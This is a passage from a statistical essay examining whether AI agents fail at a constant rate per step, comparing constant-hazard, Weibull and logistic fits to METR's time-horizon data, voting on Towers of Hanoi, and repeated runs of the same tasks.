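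Rahman and colleagues also divided mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. This share would fall if inherited mistakes became more common while agents kept making new ones at the same rate, so the drop doesn't show that agents make fewer new mistakes as they work. A direct test would take the runs that were still free of mistakes at step 10, 20 or 30 and compare how many went wrong at the next step. Such labels make that test possible, but the published averages combine all positions.

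The timing of mistakes in Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs has a similar problem. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, but this does not by itself show that the hazard is highest at the start, because run lengths were not fixed. A failing agent often continues for a long time, and every extra step makes its original mistake fall earlier as a percentage of the run. If run lengths had been fixed, the early median would be strong evidence, since a constant hazard would produce it only if about 97% of all runs failed.

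*The Horizon Gap* reviews 1,547 papers and finds no general theory that predicts how reliability falls with length. It gives two main kinds of evidence against independent errors. First, some coding agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail. Second, in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers. These collapses have no clear connection to how full the context is.

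The second observation is weaker evidence against the constant-hazard model than the survey suggests. A small, constant chance of collapse would also leave most runs healthy and ruin a few completely. Only collapses that clustered in time, or became more or less frequent during a run, would count against the model. Warning signs are better evidence that the chance of failure depends on what happened earlier in the run, because an agent that shows them is more likely to fail at the next step than one that doesn't. But if initial mistakes occurred at a constant rate and each led to a period of visible trouble, the agent's behavior would look much the same.

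### A million steps with voting

An engineer can also design a system so that the model's assumptions hold. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

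The team made a separate model call for every move instead of asking one model for the whole solution. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. No call included a long history or the reasoning from earlier calls. The team first measured error rates on random samples of moves, using positions they knew to be correct. Each model's error rate stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

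They used these rates to plan the error correction. For each move, the system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Short responses from the chosen model, gpt-4.1-mini, were wrong about once in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these chances:

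| Lead required | Error rate per move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about a thousand, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The team calculated that a lead of three votes was enough for a 95% chance of success, and the system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

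This is the most successful use of a constant error rate in any of these experiments, but the design removed most of the reasons for the rate to change. The prompt supplied the strategy, the moves were nearly uniform, and every call started afresh. When earlier researchers asked single models for the whole solution, success was high up to five or six disks and then fell to zero. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a model would solve eight disks 77% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that an error rate measured on isolated steps can be far too low for one continuous run.

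Voting also helps only when errors differ from sample to sample. Sinha and colleagues found that it barely helped Gemma 3 with the running sum. Every sample started from the same history, including any errors in it, and if a model usually gives the wrong answer, that answer will usually win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues tried to limit shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long, since the error rate rose to around 10% in responses above roughly 700 tokens (word fragments).

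Even so, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. One needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer had the required lead. If the model had chosen the same wrong answer more often than the right one on that move, more votes would have made failure more likely, however low the average error rate.

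## Fitting constant, declining and logistic failure models to METR's task data

METR's data contain only passes and failures, so any test of the constant-hazard model on them has to use the shape of the curve of success rate against task length. In May 2025, Ord argued that a constant hazard explained that shape well enough, but he abandoned the idea in February 2026. A month later, METR reported that a mistake in its fitting software had affected the slopes of its curves.

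### An exponential judged by eye

A chart in the 2025 paper shows how often six agents succeeded at different task lengths, with METR's logistic curves drawn through the results. Ord added an exponential curve for each agent. The exponential came closer to the data for some agents and the logistic for others. He published no measure of fit and called for a formal comparison.

Ord's case therefore rested mainly on simplicity, since his curve had one parameter instead of two. He claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant and that the data didn't justify assuming it rose or fell systematically.

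A visual comparison can't show which model fits better, because the curves differ by less than the noise. At half of T50, an exponential predicts 71% success and a logistic curve with β = 0.83 predicts 64%. At twice T50, they predict 25% and 36%. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, plus or minus 15 points, and on none lasting two to four hours. A constant hazard that gives 60% at one length gives 36% at twice that length, so the drop to zero fits neither curve. As a result, METR's logistic fit underestimates success on tasks of half an hour to an hour. The post warns against drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples.

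### Weibull fits and the slope test

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton did the formal fit that Ord had asked for. He used the Weibull model and found k below 1 for every AI model. Zhao summarises the results as 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people, while Ord describes the AI models as clustered around 0.6.

The values of k changed little as models improved. As expected from the matching growth of T50 and T80, progress came almost entirely from changes in the Weibull model's other parameter. That parameter scales the hazard by the same factor at every task length.

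Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models attempted largely the same tasks. If the suite contains a few short tasks that are unusually hard for AI, or a group of long ones that are unusually easy, k will come out too low for every model. The agreement between models shows that the result isn't a fluke of one agent's runs, but the choice of tasks could still explain it.

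Hamilton's comparison also gave no clear winner between the two-parameter curves. The Weibull and the logistic each gave the better fit for seven models, and the logistic was slightly ahead overall.

METR's own logistic fits allow a second test. As derived earlier, k corresponds to a slope (β) of about 1.39k, so a constant hazard (k = 1) corresponds to a slope of about 1.39. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton ran METR's code and published the slopes for 14 AI models and for people. The table converts some of them to the equivalent k.

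| | Slope (β) | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.39 | 1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| People | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The table includes the steepest and shallowest of the 14 models, and none has a slope close to 1.39. The median slope is 0.82, which corresponds to a k of 0.59, almost exactly Ord's typical value of 0.6. For people, the estimates of k roughly agree, at 0.40 from the slope and 0.37 from the Weibull fit. This agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence about agents, since both analyses used METR's data.

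A single constant hazard for the whole suite therefore fails the test, but a constant hazard within each task could still hold, because rates that differ between tasks also produce a slope below 1.39.

### Are people's success rates different?

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses people's shallower slope to define a different horizon, the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its T50. The testers did better on longer tasks, and their fitted success rate at 16 hours was 22%.

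The post also finds that AI slopes have been moving, noisily, towards the human one, and that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up. If that were right, agents would be learning to sustain long work as people do. But Zhao's later fits give Opus 4.5 a slope of 0.80 or 1.00, depending on the version of the task suite, well above the 0.56 in Hilton's table.

The human slope is a weak standard. METR considers its testers poorly motivated to finish long tasks and reports that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the work. If many attempts ended because of boredom or a scheduling conflict, the human curve partly measures whether testers stayed to the end.

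Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a humanlike k because its T50 was excellent but its T80 was only average. The Weibull fit instead gave it a k similar to that of other AI models, which he said puzzled him. A fault in METR's fitting method may explain some of the discrepancy.

### Why the fitted slopes are shallow

METR fits a logistic curve by finding the T50 and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. This technique, called regularization, can stop a curve from following noise too closely, but here it was a mistake and made every curve somewhat too shallow.

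METR found that the penalty's effect on T50 depended on the model's strength. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of the data lies to the left of its T50, and flattening the curve there moves T50 further right. For weak models, the same flattening moved T50 to the left. It generally lowered T80 for all models. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a high T50 but a disappointing T80. The penalty pushes strong models toward this pattern, but nobody has shown how much of Opus 4.5's gap it caused.

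Hilton's slopes predate the correction, so they are somewhat too low, but the correction doesn't bring them up to 1.39. Zhao fitted logistic curves with almost no penalty to METR's data for both the original and enlarged task suites.

| Model | β, original suite | β, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 |
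| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.61 |

These slopes are still below 1.39, but they also show that β depends on the task suite as well as the agent, since GPT-5's slope fell by more than a quarter when the suite changed. In Zhao's results for the enlarged suite, the three models with the longest horizons also have the three shallowest slopes. The best agents may now lose reliability more slowly on long tasks. Alternatively, failures on very easy tasks may distort the curve, as METR's note suggests.

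A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than T50. The fitting procedure penalizes each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a one-minute task and the agent fails, the penalty is ln 1,000, or 6.9. Either result on a task with even odds adds only 0.69, so one failure on a trivial task counts as much as ten results near T50. Flattening the curve reduces the penalty by slightly lowering predicted success on short tasks, but because the curve has only two parameters, it also flattens for long tasks.

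For most models, failures on long tasks constrain the long-task end of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 has few such failures, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so that end of its curve is less constrained. METR tested how short-task results affect the fit by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only raise Opus 4.6's success rate, its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9. Its T80 almost doubled, to more than two hours.

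The published horizons give a rough estimate of the slope, β, before and after the change. T80 was about a tenth of T50 before the change, which implies a β of about 0.6. After it, T80 was between 0.22 and 0.26 of T50, which implies a β of 0.9 to 1.0. Failures on easy tasks thus account for a large part of the shallow slope, but not all of it. With a constant hazard, a T50 of nine hours would mean a T80 of 2 hours 54 minutes, or about 0.32 of T50.

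Failures on easy tasks needn't have anything to do with length. An agent may misread the required output format, or the task itself may be faulty. Imagine an agent that fails 5% of tasks for such reasons and has a constant hazard on the rest:

success = 0.95 × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life on the unaffected tasks. T80 is then 0.27 of T50, compared with 0.32 for a pure constant hazard. A logistic curve with a ratio of 0.27 has a β of 1.05, so a modest number of failures unrelated to task length can look like a declining hazard. METR tried a similar cap, at 99.5% success, but only with logistic curves. A capped exponential would be a fairer test of Ord's idea than the pure exponential.

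### Which curve predicts new tasks best

METR compared its usual logistic curve with eleven alternatives. Some capped the success rate or had thicker tails, and others used squared errors, all of which reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. Several imposed no formula and followed the average success rate as task length increased. The alternatives included a Weibull curve but not a constant-hazard model.

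For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternative fits differed by a factor of about 1.5 in T50 and 2 in T80. The table shows four of the fits. METR published these horizons after correcting for noisy task lengths and also gave the percentage changes the correction made. Undoing those changes gives the approximate uncorrected horizons.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.10 |
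| Logistic capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.11 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.10 |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.19 |

The Weibull ratio implies a k of about 0.5. Capping the success rate at 99.5% changes little, which suggests Opus 4.6 fails more than one in 200 of the easy tasks.

METR then tested how well each method predicts results on tasks left out of the fit. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks. For each model and each family, METR fitted the curve without that family and used it to predict the missing results. This is a stricter test than leaving out single tasks, because the fit includes no near-copies of the tasks being predicted.

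The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best on both of METR's error measures. The Weibull, one of the nonparametric curves and most of the other logistic versions came next, with similar errors. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as it pulled harder. The differences between the models' fitted slopes are therefore mostly noise, or at least too uncertain to help with prediction. This also weakens the claim that agents' slopes are approaching the human one.

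Ord was right that one number per agent is enough, and adding a second makes predictions worse. But the slope the agents share isn't the one a constant hazard requires. The T80/T50 ratio of 0.19 implies a shared β of about 0.84, which corresponds to a k of 0.6.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models and 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope scored better on 11. Their own method, which uses one flexible curve for all the AI models to relate difficulty to human time, scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12.

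Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A logistic curve can't level off between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks hardly get harder for AI. A constant hazard per minute fits far worse there, because it implies that an agent that succeeds on 80% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 3.5% of 30-minute tasks (0.8^15).

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) uses isotonic regression instead of a fixed formula, assuming only that success never rises as tasks get longer. Across 18 models, this lowered the average squared error on held-out data by 8% compared with METR's logistic curve. METR also tried isotonic regression but doesn't list it among the best methods. The two tests may have split the data differently, and such a flexible curve gains the most when similar tasks appear in both the fitted and held-out data.

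Gulyas's horizons are useful here because T80 and T50 aren't linked by a formula. Under a constant hazard, T80 should be 0.32 times T50 for every model.

| Model | T80 | T50 | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 0.18 |
| o1-preview | 3.0 minutes | 46.5 minutes | 0.06 |
| o1 | 6.1 minutes | 1.0 hour | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.7 minutes | 57.8 minutes | 0.38 |
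| GPT-5 | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.5 hours | 3.7 hours | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 hours | 6.2 hours | 0.27 |

The ratios vary more than tenfold, and the variation follows the task suite. For models from GPT-4o to o1, T80 is a few minutes and T50 is much longer, so part or all of the flat stretch lies between them. With a constant hazard, o1-preview's T80 of three minutes would imply a T50 of about nine minutes, a fifth of what Gulyas found. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, T80 and T50 are usually both past most or all of the flat stretch, and eight of the nine models have ratios above 0.32.

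For these newer models, success falls faster between 80% and 50% than a constant hazard predicts, although the logistic and Weibull fits to the whole range suggest that it falls more slowly. The individual ratios are uncertain because an isotonic curve drops in steps, and where tasks are scarce a single step can take it from above 80% to below 50%. Gulyas reduces this problem by taking the median of many curves fitted to resampled data, but the suite still has few tasks that take several hours.

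The data are strong evidence against a single hazard rate per minute for the whole suite, but much weaker evidence for the steadily declining hazard that Ord proposed instead. A k of 0.6 averages over failures on easy tasks, a flat stretch in the success rate and a steeper fall afterwards.

A handful of tasks changed Opus 4.6's T50 by more than any reasonable alternative curve did. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the T50 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 solved two of these tasks in every run, while Opus 4.5 had solved one in a quarter of its runs and had never solved the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are legitimate.

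### Extrapolating to high reliability

Many jobs need far more than a 50% chance of success. METR suggests that some are worth automating only at 98% or above, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. No one has measured horizons at that level, so any estimate depends on extending a fitted curve. The formulas for the length at which success is s are

Weibull: T_s = T50 × (ln s / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

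Logistic: T_s = T50 × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/β)

Setting k to 1 in the first formula gives the constant hazard. The next table applies all three curves to an agent with a T50 of 12 hours. The Weibull and logistic curves have the same slope at T50.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T80 | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 16 min |
| T90 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 51 min |
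| T99 | 10 min | 37 seconds | 2 min 50 s |
| T99.9 | 62 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Success on 30-hour tasks | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| Success on 120-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

At 80% reliability, the longest horizon estimate is about twice the shortest, and at 99% it is 17 times as long. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by 10 under a constant hazard, by 16 on the logistic curve and by 46 on the Weibull. For a given T50, a declining hazard therefore means higher success rates on very long tasks than a constant hazard does, but shorter horizons for work that has to be right nearly every time.

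The choice of curve also affects forecasts. At the growth rate METR measured, T99 reaches a given task length a little over two years after T50 under a constant hazard, 2.9 years after on the logistic curve, and 3.7 years after on the Weibull.

Ord and Hamilton give different figures for the gap between the Weibull and logistic curves. Ord writes that the Weibull's T99 is one twentieth of the logistic's, while Hamilton puts the gap at a factor of ten for a success rate of 99.9%. With the values in the table, the calculation gives:

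| Success rate | Weibull horizon / T50 | Logistic horizon / T50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.00086 | 0.0039 | 4.6 times |
| 99.9% | 0.000018 | 0.00024 | 13 times |
| 99.99% | 0.0000004 | 0.000015 | 38 times |

Hamilton's figure is close to this result, but Ord's is not. Ord's gap of 20 at 99% would require a k of about 0.5 with β at 0.83, or a β of about 1.13 with k at 0.6. An individual model could have either value, so Ord's figure may come from a particular pair of fits. Such estimates are fragile, since lowering k from 0.6 to 0.5 increases the gap more than fourfold.

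METR's data can't distinguish these two curves. At 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, their predictions differ by only two percentage points. On one-minute tasks, the Weibull predicts 98.7% success and the logistic 99.6%, a difference that a few faulty tasks could easily hide. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that time horizons at 99% success are deeply uncertain.

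To measure them directly, METR says it would need about 300 tasks in each band of task lengths, and the tasks would have to be highly diverse. Its whole suite has 228 tasks, which range from seconds to 30 hours. Three hundred is a reasonable number because an agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score would be barely enough to show that an agent's rate is above 99%. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't remove the need for diverse tasks, because the agent might fail on a kind of task that the suite doesn't include.

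The other condition is that far fewer than 1% of the tasks are broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% are impossible, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated T99 is zero for every agent. The logistic curve hides this problem because it always approaches 100% on short tasks. METR's cap of 99.5% drew on research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Adding that cap to the logistic curve in the table hardly changes T80, but it cuts T99 from 2 minutes 50 seconds to about 75 seconds. T99.9 no longer exists, because the capped curve never reaches 99.9%.

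Even 80% horizons depend heavily on which statistical model is fitted. METR's logistic curve ties T80 to T50, so an agent that improves on its hardest tasks can get a lower T80 without doing worse on anything. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original estimate of T80 was 15 minutes and Gulyas's is 22. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are much harder for AI than their length suggests. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found 80% horizons for recent leading AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's result is so low partly because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates.

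## What repeated attempts at the same task show

If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. METR's curve would look the same in either case, but running each task repeatedly can show the difference.

METR makes such repeated runs, normally six per task, and the results fall between the two extremes. GPT-5 has a T50 of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

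### Six runs of each task

If all tasks of the same length have the same success rate, p, the chance that six independent runs all succeed is p^6. At T50, where p is 1/2, that is 1 in 64. Under a constant hazard, GPT-5's chance is highest at the short end of the band, where p is 2^(−90/137), or 63%, and p^6 is 6.5%.

No other shared success rate fits the results better. For a third of the tasks to succeed on all six attempts, p would have to be 83%, and then only about one task in 45,000 would fail on all six.

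Letting the hazard differ between tasks brings the prediction closer to the observed results. If each task has its own constant hazard and the hazards follow an exponential distribution, the average success rate follows a logistic curve with β = 1. The chance of six successes in six attempts is then 1/(1 + 6t/T50), which is 1 in 7 at T50 and 1 in 5 at 90 minutes. At T50, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every count from zero to six successes is equally likely.

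| | Always succeeds | Always fails | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task a coin toss | 1.6% | 1.6% | 97% |
| Exponentially distributed hazards, at T50 | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| GPT-5, as METR reports it | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| Half the tasks within reach, half not | 50% | 50% | 0% |

METR's figures are rounded and the band can't contain many tasks, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If there were only 20 tasks, the most favourable shared rate would produce seven or more perfect scores less than once in 5,000 tries, and the exponential mixture would do so about 2% of the time. In a later note, METR gives the typical number of attempts as eight rather than six, which lowers the predicted share of tasks with perfect scores to at most 2.6% for the shared rate and to 1 in 9 for the mixture at T50.

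The tasks' success rates must cluster near 0% and 100% to reproduce the observed thirds. A beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, fits if about a third of the tasks have success rates above 90% and another third have rates below 10%. If each task has a constant hazard, about a third of two-hour tasks have half-lives of more than 13 hours and another third have half-lives of less than 36 minutes.

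One alternative fit in METR's note allows success rates to differ between tasks of equal length, but by far too little. It sets the variance of the success rates at a tenth of the largest possible value, while matching the thirds requires about seven tenths. Under METR's setting, an agent would succeed six times out of six on only about 4.5% of tasks at T50.

Because of this spread, an agent that has failed a task once has only about a 15% chance of succeeding on the next attempt under the fitted beta distribution, compared with 50% if every task were a coin toss. The spread also means that repeated runs of the same task add little to the estimate of an average success rate. Six runs of one task give about as much information as 1.3 runs of different tasks, which helps explain why a handful of tasks can move a model's horizon so far.

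Some of the consistency may come from METR's pass mark for tasks with continuous scores. An agent whose work is always slightly worse than the human standard fails every run, and a slightly better agent passes every run.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, shows the same tendency on METR's 34 public tasks. It succeeded in every run on 28, failed every run on three and had mixed results on the other three. These tasks vary widely in length and many are easy for it, so this split is weaker evidence than GPT-5's about tasks near T50. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of runs on one of the three tasks that its predecessor always failed, a symbolic regression problem.

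### What this leaves of the constant hazard

The repeated runs rule out any model in which the chance of success depends only on a task's length, including one with a single hazard rate for the whole suite. They don't rule out a constant hazard rate within each task.

Combining the repeats with METR's curve gives a stricter test. Under a constant hazard λ, the probability of succeeding six times in a row on a task of length t is (e^(−λt))^6 = e^(−λ·6t), which is also the probability of succeeding once on a task six times as long with the same hazard. If the mix of hazards is the same at every length, the share of tasks that GPT-5 passes six times out of six should match its average success rate on tasks six times as long.

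GPT-5 should then succeed on about a third of tasks near 13 hours 42 minutes, six times its T50. The logistic curve gives 12% with the slope Zhao fitted for GPT-5 on the original suite (1.11) and 20% with the slope for the enlarged one (0.79). So GPT-5 does worse on long tasks than its consistency on two-hour tasks would suggest. Its hazard may rise within each task, or the longer tasks may include more of the kinds it does badly on. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents become more reliable as they work, because METR has few tasks of that length.

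### Typical and marginal horizons

If tasks of equal length differ this much, "80% success at 15 minutes" is ambiguous. Moss addressed this in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* with item response theory, the statistics behind school examinations, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Moss treated the AI models as students and METR's tasks as questions. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but each task also has a random component that makes it harder or easier than its length suggests.

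The random components were large. Moss converts a task's difficulty into an equivalent length, which is the time people need for an average task that is equally hard for AI. For a sizable share of the tasks, this equivalent length is about 22 times the recorded length.

This spread explains why Moss gives two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one above and one below METR's 15 minutes. Moss's "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty, is 21 minutes, and the "marginal" horizon, for a task picked at random, is 0.8 minutes.

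The two agree at 50%, because unusually easy tasks raise the average success rate as much as unusually hard ones lower it. They differ at 80%, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80.

Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and this is right for anyone who gives an agent a task without knowing how hard it will be. But a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes is hard to reconcile with Claude's results. A marginal success rate is the average over tasks of a given length, so calculating it from the raw data requires no theory of difficulty. Gulyas's isotonic regression, which follows those averages, crosses 80% at about 22 minutes. Moss's model assumes the same spread of difficulty at every length, so it will predict too many failures on short tasks if the spread is much wider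 among long tasks.

Moss first wrote that METR's method gives roughly the typical horizon. In a related objection, one of METR's researchers replied that it is closer to the marginal horizon, because the logistic curve is fitted to all runs on all tasks at each length, so hard tasks lower it. Moss withdrew the statement but doubted that METR's figure exactly matches either definition.

The same researcher compared T80 estimates for the newest model in Moss's analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was 42 minutes, while Moss's were around 110 minutes for the typical horizon and about 5 minutes for the marginal one. The researcher thinks METR's curve is too shallow because the recorded task lengths contain errors and tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Correcting for the errors alone should raise T80 to the true marginal horizon, and correcting for both should raise it further,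 to the typical horizon. By this reasoning, the marginal horizon should be longer than METR's estimate, but Moss's is far shorter.

The Bayesian model whose T80s were about twice METR's supports the researcher's ordering, because it also computes marginal horizons. Its T50s are often somewhat higher too, so part of the difference may come from the choice of data. Most of the results are within METR's uncertainty ranges.

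The statistician who built it suspects that the disagreement with Moss comes from untimed tasks, whose lengths are guessed. Moss's model treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty. The statistician handled timed and untimed tasks separately and defined the horizon on timed tasks only. Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter marginal horizons. According to the statistician, only about five of the 30 longest tasks have human times, so the problem is worst among the tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest models.

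Other researchers have started to study the differences in difficulty directly. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same kind of item-response model on several benchmarks to relate a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes people. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* compares each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length, then checks whether the difference is related to about 25 features of the task. These include how close the task is to a model's training data and whether the agent can easily check its exact score.

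### How errors in task length flatten the curve

METR's note estimates the size of the timing errors. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging attempts reduces the error, so with two successful attempts, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about two.

Errors in recorded task length flatten the curve even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. This would happen, for example, if an agent had a constant hazard and a half-life of two hours, but half of the tasks took half their recorded length and the other half took double.

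| Recorded length | Success with correct lengths | Success with the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 48% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 13% |

Among tasks labeled long, most successes come from tasks that are shorter than their label. Among tasks labeled short, the extra failures come from tasks that are longer than their label. Fitting a curve to the last column would make the hazard appear to decline, although the agent's hazard is constant.

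Task-length errors of the size METR estimates could partly explain the shallow slopes in its data. By a standard approximation for averaging a logistic curve over random errors, a true slope (β) of 1.39 would appear as about 1.26 if every task had two successful human timings, and as about 1.05 if every length were a researcher's estimate. Zhao's fitted slopes range from 0.61 to 1.11, and most are lower than these errors alone would produce.

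METR tried to remove the effect with a method called SIMEX, which adds more random errors to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons change, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowers T50 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises T80 by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. These horizons imply a slope of about 0.77, up from about 0.6 before the correction but still far below the 1.39 that a constant hazard would give.

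The corrected T50 is lower because the longest recorded times are probably the most exaggerated. The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR doubled the errors, Opus 4.6's T50 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. The cruder correction of capping every task length at eight hours lowers the T50s of recent models by only 10–15%.

Timing errors also make tasks in the same band differ more than they should, but they can't explain GPT-5's thirds alone. Even if every length were a researcher's estimate, GPT-5 with a single constant hazard would succeed on all six attempts at about 10% of tasks recorded at T50, and about 16% at the short end of the band. The rest of the gap has to come from real differences between tasks.

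### Success rates by type of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) shows such differences in everyday work by estimating how often coding agents complete, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate between 1 August and 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

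These two rates aren't adjusted for task length. OpenAI reports success rates by length separately, so the coding tasks may be longer. Under a single constant hazard, the coding tasks would have to be about six times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain the whole difference, which is quite possible.

But OpenAI's figures by task length suggest that length doesn't fully explain the gap. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If success kept falling at that slow rate, the coding tasks would have to be nearly 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks for length alone to explain the gap. It is more plausible that the two types of work also differ in difficulty.

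Success also falls too slowly between the two bands to fit a single constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, turning 46% into about 21%. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, where squaring would have given 5%. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, but so would the researchers' choices about what to delegate, since they may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could also explain some of the improvement since March.

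### Repeated runs on deduction problems

Deduction experiments could answer the question more clearly, since their problems have exact lengths and are easy to repeat, but most report only one attempt per problem. The seqBench experiments are an exception, with five runs of each maze, but Ramezanali and colleagues don't report how many mazes a model solved in all five runs, in some or in none.

That breakdown would help show whether failures are random or depend on the maze. At 59 moves, where the fitted curve gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a 50% success rate, the model would solve about 3% of the mazes in all five runs if its errors were purely random, but half of them in all five if its failures depended entirely on the maze. The average success rate could fall exponentially with length in either case.

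One finding suggests that the particular maze matters. Ramezanali and colleagues found that models with shorter horizons sometimes solved a complex maze perfectly while models with longer horizons failed. This could easily be luck on a single run, but the comparison appears to use each maze's average over the five runs, so a perfect score would mean five successes. A model with a 20% chance of solving any given maze of that length would succeed five times out of five on only about one maze in 3,000.

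The only repeated samples of individual steps come from the voting in Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi system. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, which would almost never happen if every move had the same error rate of about one in a thousand, so at least some errors depended on the particular move. This tests only single moves. METR gives counts for GPT-5, but nobody has yet published the same counts for multi-step deductions.

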